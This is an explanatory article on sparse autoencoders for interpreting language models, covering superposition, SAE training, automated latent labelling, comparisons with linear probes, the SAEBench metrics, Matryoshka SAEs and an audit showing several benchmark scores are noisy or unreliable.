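# Judging sparse autoencoders by their usefulness or by the concepts they discover

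## What is a sparse autoencoder, and by what two standards is it judged?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. Researchers call these parts latents. A latent is inactive on most inputs, and the inputs that activate it often have something obvious in common, such as being in Arabic script or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are good tools. Some judge them by whether they beat simpler methods at practical tasks, and others by whether they reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

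### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network adds to these numbers before passing them to the next layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 entries, so you can picture it as a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

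Most work on SAEs assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

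A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its output is one number. Some neurons respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing it active.

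The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. Interference matters little if each concept is absent from most inputs, because two concepts that interfere are then seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy network that had two dimensions for five concepts. When the concepts were often present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it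 represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, though, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This can happen because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single cue. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token after four equally common, mutually exclusive cues, each with its own correct continuation. If the neuron fires for one cue, the model can assign that cue's continuation a probability of 1, but it must split its probability evenly among three continuations otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two cues, the model always splits its probability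 between two continuations, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. According to the same review, methods of the SAE family can find interpretable parts even where there is no superposition, so readable latents are not evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If concepts lie along directions that no neuron matches, somebody has to find the directions. An SAE does this with two layers. The encoder takes the activations *x* for one token and computes a list *z*, usually much longer, with one number per latent. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

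z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

*E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *e* and *d* are lists of constants, and training adjusts all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is *d* plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. For example, if a latent for bridges has the value 5, a latent for San Francisco has the value 2 and all others are off, then x̂ is *d* plus five times the bridge direction plus two times the San Francisco direction.

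The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' activation values multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Under this loss, a latent should be active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. However, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every value in *z* tiny and every direction in *D* correspondingly long. Some designs prevent this by fixing the length of the directions; *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

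The two most important settings of an SAE are its width and its L0. Width is the number of latents, which caps how many concepts the SAE can distinguish. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. At a given width, a lower L0 makes the code sparser but usually makes the reconstruction worse. In the design above, L0 depends on λ, which researchers have to tune by trial. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used an encoder called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This sets L0 to *k* and removes the penalty term from the loss. L0 can be far smaller than the width. The widest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

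The loss has no term for concepts or for what the model goes on to do with its activations. It is a proxy metric, a score that researchers use in place of a quality they care about but cannot measure directly. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width with one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers hope that at moderate settings the most economical description of the activations is also one that people can understand. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working, found nothing satisfactory, and instead used a mixture of measures that included reading the latents themselves.

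### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent is only a direction and a rule for when it is active. To find out what it stands for, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most, and look for what they have in common. For one latent in the 34-million SAE, the top passages all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and that became its label.

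Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models do most of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that earlier researchers had devised for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Scores for the first five latents of one SAE ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest was for a latent that responded to the number 5 (and, more weakly, to personal names), followed by latents for the letter W (0.55), parts of personal names (0.33) and legal terms (0.19). The lowest-scoring description, "actions performed by a subject or object", did not help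 predict its latent's activity.

A good score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The far too broad description "stop" still scored high, because the scoring method gave much more weight to covering active cases than to excluding inactive ones. Labels also tend to describe a latent's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens on which an Arabic-script latent's activation exceeded 5 were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those on which it was barely active. Even 25% is far above the 0.13% of training tokens that were in Arabic script, but the label fits the strong activations much better than the weak ones.

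### From small models to GPT-4

Sparse dictionary learning, the mathematics behind SAEs, dates from the 1990s, and the two 2023 papers made the case for applying it to language models through SAEs. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues reported that latents in two small Pythia models had higher interpretability scores than neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods produce, though the advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer. In October Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024. Anthropic made a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers by increasing the activation of the bridge latent. A month later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. These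 larger SAEs had defects. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's widest one were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's were dead, but when the researchers replaced GPT-4's original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. During 2024 other groups released large collections of SAEs for open models, and comparisons with rival methods became much easier to run.

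### Probes

The most important alternative to a sparse autoencoder is the linear probe, an older and simpler tool. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes probing as training a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the input. To detect happy tweets, for example, a researcher collects tweets, labels each as happy or not, records the model's activations on each, and fits a weight for every number in the activation list. The probe then classifies a tweet using the weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The weights also define a direction in activation space, so a probe is similar to a latent, though the two are trained very differently.

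A *k*-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only *k* of its inputs. Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to neurons; with *k* = 1, the probe shows whether any single neuron tracks a given concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to SAE latents. It selects the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then fits a classifier on those alone. If a few latents are enough to classify the examples accurately, the SAE has isolated the concept fairly well.

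Unlike both kinds of probe, an SAE does not need labelled examples. It trains on activations from ordinary text (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues), and its latents are described afterwards. To train a probe, somebody has to name the concept first and collect examples of it, and the choice of examples partly determines what the probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If it is trained only on people's names, some of them politicians', nothing in the data separates "is a politician" from "is about politics". An SAE avoids this problem because nobody chooses its concepts in advance, but for the same reason it may have no latent for the concept a researcher wants.

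### Two standards and no answer key

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really help people understand models, they should improve performance on a "real, hard-to-fake" task. This standard of usefulness requires a downstream task, whose success can be defined without mentioning interpretability, and a baseline, which is a simpler method that attempts the same task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied the standard to detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were interested in out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, meaning performance on test data that differ in kind from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, and partly for that reason the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

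The harmful-intent test is a known-concept task because the researchers named the concept before looking for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs in *Position*, arguing that they are strongest when the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. One of their examples is the question of what a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem, which might be a mood, a metre or a word for the next line to end on. A researcher would have to guess the answer before she could train a probe for it, but with an SAE she can look at which latents are active and read their labels. The standard here is conceptual discovery, which means finding a concept that answers a question when the researcher could not have named it beforehand. The concept may already be familiar to her, as long as she did not know it was the answer.

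Choosing between the standards would be easier if researchers could compare an SAE's latents with a list of the concepts the model really uses. No such list exists for any language model, and researchers have not agreed on what would belong on it. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a "feature", their word for such a concept, and commit only loosely to one. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. High accuracy at spotting harmful prompts shows agreement with the people who labelled the prompts, but not necessarily with the model's internal categories. Even if researchers change a latent and see the output change, the concept they discovered may be one of several workable ways to divide up the same activity.

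That last possibility is a practical worry because the latents vary with the researcher's choices. Instrument-dependence means that the concepts found depend on the SAE's width, sparsity, design, training data or random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model can yield different sets of concepts, even when both reconstruct its activations about equally well. A wider SAE may have several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to fire on cases that a more specific one covers instead (feature absorption). Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in their SAE with 34 million latents, and a latent for popular tourist attractions that also responds to the bridge in their SAE with one million. Those two latents could coexist in a single SAE, so the pair illustrates the worry but doesn't prove it.

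A useful SAE would have learned different concepts under different settings. How much that matters depends largely on what people wanted from SAEs. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a discussion of the DeepMind results that many people had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. For them, this dependence on settings is bad news. Marks himself was happy to treat SAEs as "fancy clustering" loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and people don't expect two clusterings of the same data to agree exactly.

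## What does SAEBench measure, and what did it find?

Through most of 2024, researchers who proposed a new SAE design usually defended it only by comparing how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues thought this was too narrow and built SAEBench, which gives every SAE eight scores. They did not combine the scores into one because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They released a trial version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, and published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, that July.

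They also trained their own SAEs to make the comparisons fair. They used seven designs, three widths (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents) and six target values of L0 between 20 and 640 on each of two language models, for a total of 252 SAEs by the count in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The models were Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each model, all the SAEs were trained on the same middle layer and the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so a difference in scores should come from the design, the width or the L0. The main results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differ most clearly.

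Most of the designs differ in how they select active latents. ReLU and TopK work as in the previous section. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs change the structure of the network, and P-anneal changes the penalty. The seventh design, Matryoshka, uses BatchTopK but changes what the latents reconstruct.

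### Reconstruction and readable labels

Two of the eight scores need no labelled concepts. The first is loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still works when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

*H* is the model's ordinary loss when it predicts the next token, *H** is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and *H₀* is its loss when the activations are all zeros. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction did no harm, and 0 means that it was as bad as deleting the activations. If *H* is 2, *H** is 3 and *H₀* is 12, the score is (3 − 12) / (2 − 12), or 0.9, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 3 would be serious damage to a language model. Scores look high partly because deleting the activations raises the loss so much.

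The second is automated interpretability, in which a language model again describes a latent and tests the description on new passages. Here GPT-4o mini only has to say which of 14 passages activate the latent (four do, and ten are random), and the score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "no" would get about ten of the 14 right, so a score of 0.7 is little evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

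### Finding a labelled concept

Sparse probing applies the *k*-sparse probes of the previous section to 35 yes-or-no tasks. These include telling nurses' biographies from those of other professionals, identifying a text's language or programming language, and sorting news stories by topic. For each task, the researchers fit a probe on 4,000 examples and test it on 1,000 more. They report results for one, two and five latents but concentrate on one, because an autoencoder would be easiest for a person to understand if each concept had a single latent.

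The absorption score measures how often a general latent fails on cases that more specific latents have taken over. Measuring this requires a concept whose instances are beyond dispute, so the researchers use spelling. For each letter, they train a linear probe to detect tokens that begin with it, and they treat the probe's direction as the model's true direction for that concept. They then identify the SAE's main latent for the letter, along with any others that noticeably improve the classification. For tokens that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate what fraction of the SAE's output along the probe's direction comes from other latents. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 unit along this direction on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3, the absorption score for that token is 3/4. Lower scores are better, but the published charts show one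 minus the score so that higher is better throughout.

### Changing what the model does

RAVEL, which other researchers devised, tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, a model initially places Paris in France and gives its language as French. Researchers run the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, copy some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris, and put the decoded result back into the model. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

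The unlearning score measures whether researchers can use an SAE to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They look for latents that are often active on biology texts but seldom on Wikipedia articles, and set those latents to a negative value whenever they activate. They try 16 combinations of settings and keep those under which the model retains over 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects such as American history. The score depends on how low the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology falls under those settings. Only one of the existing unlearning tests was usable, because Gemma-2-2B had too little of the knowledge that the others test.

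### Spurious correlation removal, step by step

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether an SAE stores two concepts in separate latents. It builds on SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to its task. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an automatic score. One of its examples uses short biographies of professors and nurses.

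The researchers first train a linear probe on a deliberately biased set, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns a mixture of profession and gender. They then test it on a balanced set, half of which consists of female professors and male nurses. For that half, any answer the probe gives is right about one attribute and wrong about the other, so its average accuracy across the two attributes can't exceed 75% on the full set. The Pythia-70M results fit this limit, as the biased probe was 72% accurate on profession and 77% accurate on gender.

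Next the researchers look for the SAE's gender latents, with the help of a second probe that they have trained to detect gender. They give each latent a number:

(latent's direction · gender probe's direction) × (average activation for one gender − average activation for the other)

A latent gets a large score, positive or negative, if its direction affects the gender probe and it is much more active on biographies of one gender. The researchers set the highest-ranking latents to zero (20 of them in SAEBench's main results) and test the original, biased probe again. In the 2024 experiments, with the best-performing SAE on Pythia-70M, profession accuracy rose from 72% to 91% and gender accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, almost to chance.

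The score compares this improvement with the largest one possible:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession − accuracy before)

If the directly trained probe were 95% accurate, for example, the score would be (0.91 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.72), or about 0.83. On Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe had learned mostly profession (86% accuracy, against 64% for gender), so there was little to gain from removing gender. The researchers removed profession instead, and gender accuracy rose to 83%. A classifier that ignores profession to predict gender better has no practical use, but either direction works for comparing SAEs.

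SCR needs two concepts that are correlated in the data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to any set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train one probe per class, zero the latents most relevant to one class, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the difference for dentists is 0.28.

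### Better reconstruction, but not better scores

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. The other scores did not rank the designs in even roughly this order, so reconstruction is not a good guide to all of them. Matryoshka was fifth on reconstruction, but at the L0 values that researchers typically use, it had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and the best or nearly the best for sparse probing. P-anneal reconstructed worse than Gated but had less absorption.

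Reconstruction was still somewhat informative, since the ReLU design was the worst at it and also came last on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But at the largest width and an L0 above 200, ReLU was the best design at sparse probing with one latent. A good deal of the field's effort had gone into the five designs meant mainly to improve reconstruction, yet Karvonen and colleagues often found it hard to see any difference between them on the other scores.

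Training details could matter more than the design. In the December 2024 version, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. The researchers then improved their ReLU training method, and in the new results ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They think the earlier ReLU SAEs looked good because so many of their latents were dead.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the activations once, using all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE has to do it several times, using only the first part of its list of latents each time. In the 65,536-latent version on Gemma-2-2B, the parts contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all of them. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss is:

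loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the sum runs over the five sizes. The first 2,048 latents therefore have to produce a good reconstruction on their own, which favours broad concepts that apply to many inputs. Suppose one of them stands for "starts with S" but doesn't activate on "short" because a latent much further down the list covers that word. The full reconstruction could still be good, but the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would lack the "starts with S" information, and the loss would go up.

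Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, their absorption score was 0.05 rather than 0.49, and they explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. They needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Training took about 50% longer. When the researchers gave the smaller parts less weight in the loss, the reconstruction harmed the language model's predictions less, but absorption and SCR got worse. Researchers can therefore adjust this tradeoff to some extent.

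Two of the four people who developed Matryoshka SAEs, Karvonen and Nanda, also worked on SAEBench, and the evidence from outside the benchmark is mixed. Bussmann and colleagues made artificial data with known, nested concepts. An ordinary SAE's general latents turned off whenever a specific latent was active, but those of a Matryoshka SAE stayed on. On a chess-playing model, where the board state provides known concepts to test against, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and they did slightly worse at high L0. They also showed no advantage on SCR on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that so small a model may not represent concepts such as professions robustly enough for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs on language models comes largely from Gemma-2-2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*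 (2025) also notes that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity.

### No best width or L0

Making an SAE wider improved some scores and worsened others, and the best L0 differed between scores. The table lists the main trends Karvonen and colleagues found.

| Score | Effect of a wider SAE | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
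| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Sparse probing | Little change | Usually moderate |
| Absorption | Worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| TPP | Worse in the widest SAEs tested | Above 400 |

The widest SAEs, with up to about a million latents, came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They showed the same trade-off as the smaller SAEs, with better reconstruction and labels but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

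Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs do worse because of feature splitting. If a wide SAE spreads gender over 50 narrow latents, setting 20 of them to zero leaves much of the concept in place. Another possible explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. To check this, the researchers tried removing between 5 and 500 latents, and most designs still did worse when wider. The wide SAEs may also be undertrained, since they saw no more data than the narrow ones.

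The best L0 depended on the metric. SAEs scored best on RAVEL and TPP at L0 values above 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 in which earlier researchers had found the most readable latents. Karvonen and colleagues guess that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to separate. SCR scores were highest at moderate values, which is surprising because SCR is so similar to TPP. The team recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports some of the same patterns on Qwen-2.5-3B, where latents were again easiest to interpret at low L0 and absorption again rose with the SAE's capacity.

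A researcher who wants readable latents would therefore choose a different SAE for the same model than one who wants clean edits, and the two would find different sets of concepts in it. This is unremarkable if SAEs are judged by usefulness, because people choose tools to suit the job. But it is a difficulty for anyone who hoped that better scores would lead to one correct set of concepts. The scores may disagree partly because some of them are faulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reported that SCR and TPP fail several checks at their standard settings.

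### How far the scores measure usefulness

When Karvonen and colleagues released the trial version of SAEBench, they called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". Making a classifier ignore gender is clearly a downstream task, and so is unlearning. Sparse probing and absorption are not downstream tasks, and the paper calls them diagnostic.

Usefulness also depends on the alternatives, and SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with other SAEs. Its charts include one simple baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers say that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and that they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of qualities. In their 2024 paper on concept erasure, they also said that they aimed to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on existing ways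 to remove a concept. This is reasonable, because a task can show which of two SAEs separates concepts better even if nobody should use an SAE for that task. But it means that ranking first on SAEBench is not a reason to use an SAE instead of a probe.

SAEs scored below supervised methods on sparse probing, RAVEL and SCR. On the sparse probing tasks, a classifier that uses a single entry of Gemma-2-2B's activation list gets 65%, and all the SAEs beat it. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another design, reports 71% to 76% for three kinds of SAE on the same layer. A probe that could use all the activations reached 94%, though in a separate test on Pythia-1B. On RAVEL, the same three kinds of SAE scored between 0.70 and 0.73, while a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.87. On SCR, the three kinds of SAE scored between 0.20 and 0.27, where 1 is the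 score of a probe trained directly on the right concept, so removing latents closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The automatic version of SCR would also be odd to use in practice. To find the gender latents, the researchers need a gender probe, which they cannot train on the biased set because gender and profession are perfectly correlated there. They need biographies in which the two vary separately. A team that had these could usually label the professions as well and train an unbiased classifier from the start.

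### How far they measure discovery

Six of the eight scores depend on concepts that people had already named, such as first letters, professions, product categories and the countries of cities. These known-concept tasks involve only a tiny part of each SAE. With one latent per task, the 35 sparse probing tasks use at most 35 of 65,536 latents, or about 0.05%. A latent that represented an important concept nobody had thought of would not raise these scores. Karvonen and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations, and add that the scores may miss what researchers learn by examining latents by hand.

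Loss recovered covers every latent but involves no concepts. That leaves automated interpretability, which samples latents without regard to any list of concepts. A high score shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, but the description may be of no interest to anyone. It may not even reflect anything that the language model learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, which had learned nothing. The SAEs from the real model did much better at sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better at automated interpretability. (On TPP the SAEs from the random copy actually came out ahead, though the researchers warn that scores from two different models are hard to compare.)

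SHIFT, the method behind SCR, comes closer to testing discovery, because the person looking through the latents needs no gender labels and could notice that the classifier relies on gender. In the professor-and-nurse case on Pythia-70M, switching off gender latents across the model raised accuracy on profession from 59% to 88%. SCR replaces this person with a probe for a concept the researchers have already chosen, so that a computer can produce the score in minutes. No SAEBench score measures whether someone who had not been told about gender would have found it among the latents.

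## Do good benchmark scores show that real concepts were found?

Researchers have no list of a language model's real concepts, so they often treat good benchmark scores as a sign that an SAE has found some. A real concept is one that the model itself represents, rather than a pattern that comes only from the text or from the SAE's construction. But if an SAE could score just as well without finding any real concepts, a high score would be weak evidence of them. Researchers can investigate this by auditing the scores, as Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, did in May 2026, or by running a control, which means scoring something that should do badly and checking that it does.

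### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with 65,536 latents from the Gemma Scope collection, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as the latents that the automated interpretability test samples. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs was noise. From the standard deviation of the five runs, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a researcher who has scored each of them once can be 95% confident that they differ:

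smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

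The sae-probes score is a newer version of sparse probing that SAEBench's developers added after publishing the paper. TPP was by far the noisiest score relative to its size, with a standard deviation of 39% of its mean when ten latents were removed. Ordinary sparse probing was much less noisy, but its noise still matters because SAE designs tend to get similar scores. The three kinds of SAE in the previous section scored between 71% and 76% on ordinary sparse probing, a range only slightly wider than the smallest reliable difference.

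### Scores over the course of training

A steady score can still fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones, so Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points along the way. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing and automated interpretability all improved with training. TPP improved when the test removed up to ten latents, but both TPP and SCR got worse for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more. Even at ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

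Chanin takes the decline as a clear sign that the scores are faulty, since a trained SAE should be better than a barely trained one. That assumption is reasonable but not certain. Longer training could conceivably split concepts among more latents, as Karvonen and colleagues suspected greater width does, and then a falling score would be accurate. The training curves can't show which explanation is correct, which is one reason to want data where the right answer is known.

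Chanin also tested whether the scores could separate similar SAEs, since researchers mostly use the scores to compare small design changes. The second set of SAEs were all Matryoshka and differed only in how many nested sizes the training used at each step (one, two, three or four). Chanin trained each variant three times from different seeds, for 300 million tokens, and then split the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. If the scores were purely random, the variant would account for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

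Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that were not dead. The others were RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one latent and with five. Even for sae-probes, the variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, a different variant came first with each of the three seeds. (That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it adds little to the other evidence, but it does show what a researcher who trained each variant only once would be relying on.)

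The four variants may have been equally good at representing concepts, in which case a score that didn't separate them was right. They did differ in reconstruction, where all three seeds gave the same ranking, but the previous section showed that better reconstruction needn't mean better concepts. The different scores also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. So SAEBench can reveal large differences between SAEs, but it can't yet guide the small design choices researchers most often use it for.

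### Agreement with known features

The third test used artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a program that generates activations without a language model. The version in the audit has 16,384 random directions, called features, and produces each activation list by adding up a few of them in varying amounts. Some features are active far more often than others. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. After training an SAE only on the sums, researchers can compare its latents with the original features.

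Artificial data are simpler than a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE design is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails even on data built so that every concept is a direction. They also report that the benchmark reproduces several things researchers have seen in real SAEs, including good reconstruction alongside poor latents.

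Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs and seven values of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, so one would expect it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure each SAE's true quality, Chanin paired every latent with a feature, choosing the pairs that matched best overall, and averaged the cosine similarity within pairs. Chanin then checked whether artificial versions of the SAEBench tests ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure did.

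Sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But on the easiest tasks, with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP's correlation was essentially zero (−0.03) with ten latents removed. SCR's was 0.65 at ten latents, but −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at those two settings. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by copying 4,096 of the true features into it. With ten latents removed, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

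This makes it less likely that the falling scores in the training runs reflected a real decline in quality. The case against SCR is weaker than the case against TPP, though. SCR's correlation was still positive at 20 latents, the number used in SAEBench's main results. When Chanin tested three variations of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores, which are part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Without them, that evidence comes mainly from absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and from RAVEL. The artificial test could not include RAVEL, which needs a language model to edit, or automated interpretability, which needs text to describe.

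Chanin attributes the success of sae-probes to two choices. First, it uses 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, compared with five in ordinary sparse probing, so the peculiarities of any one dataset affect the average less. Second, it tries several strengths of the penalty on each probe's weights and keeps the one that works best on held-out examples, so the result depends less on a guessed setting. Both changes could make the other tests' scores more precise, but SAEs that have missed most of the real concepts can still score high.

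### How many of the true features an SAE recovers

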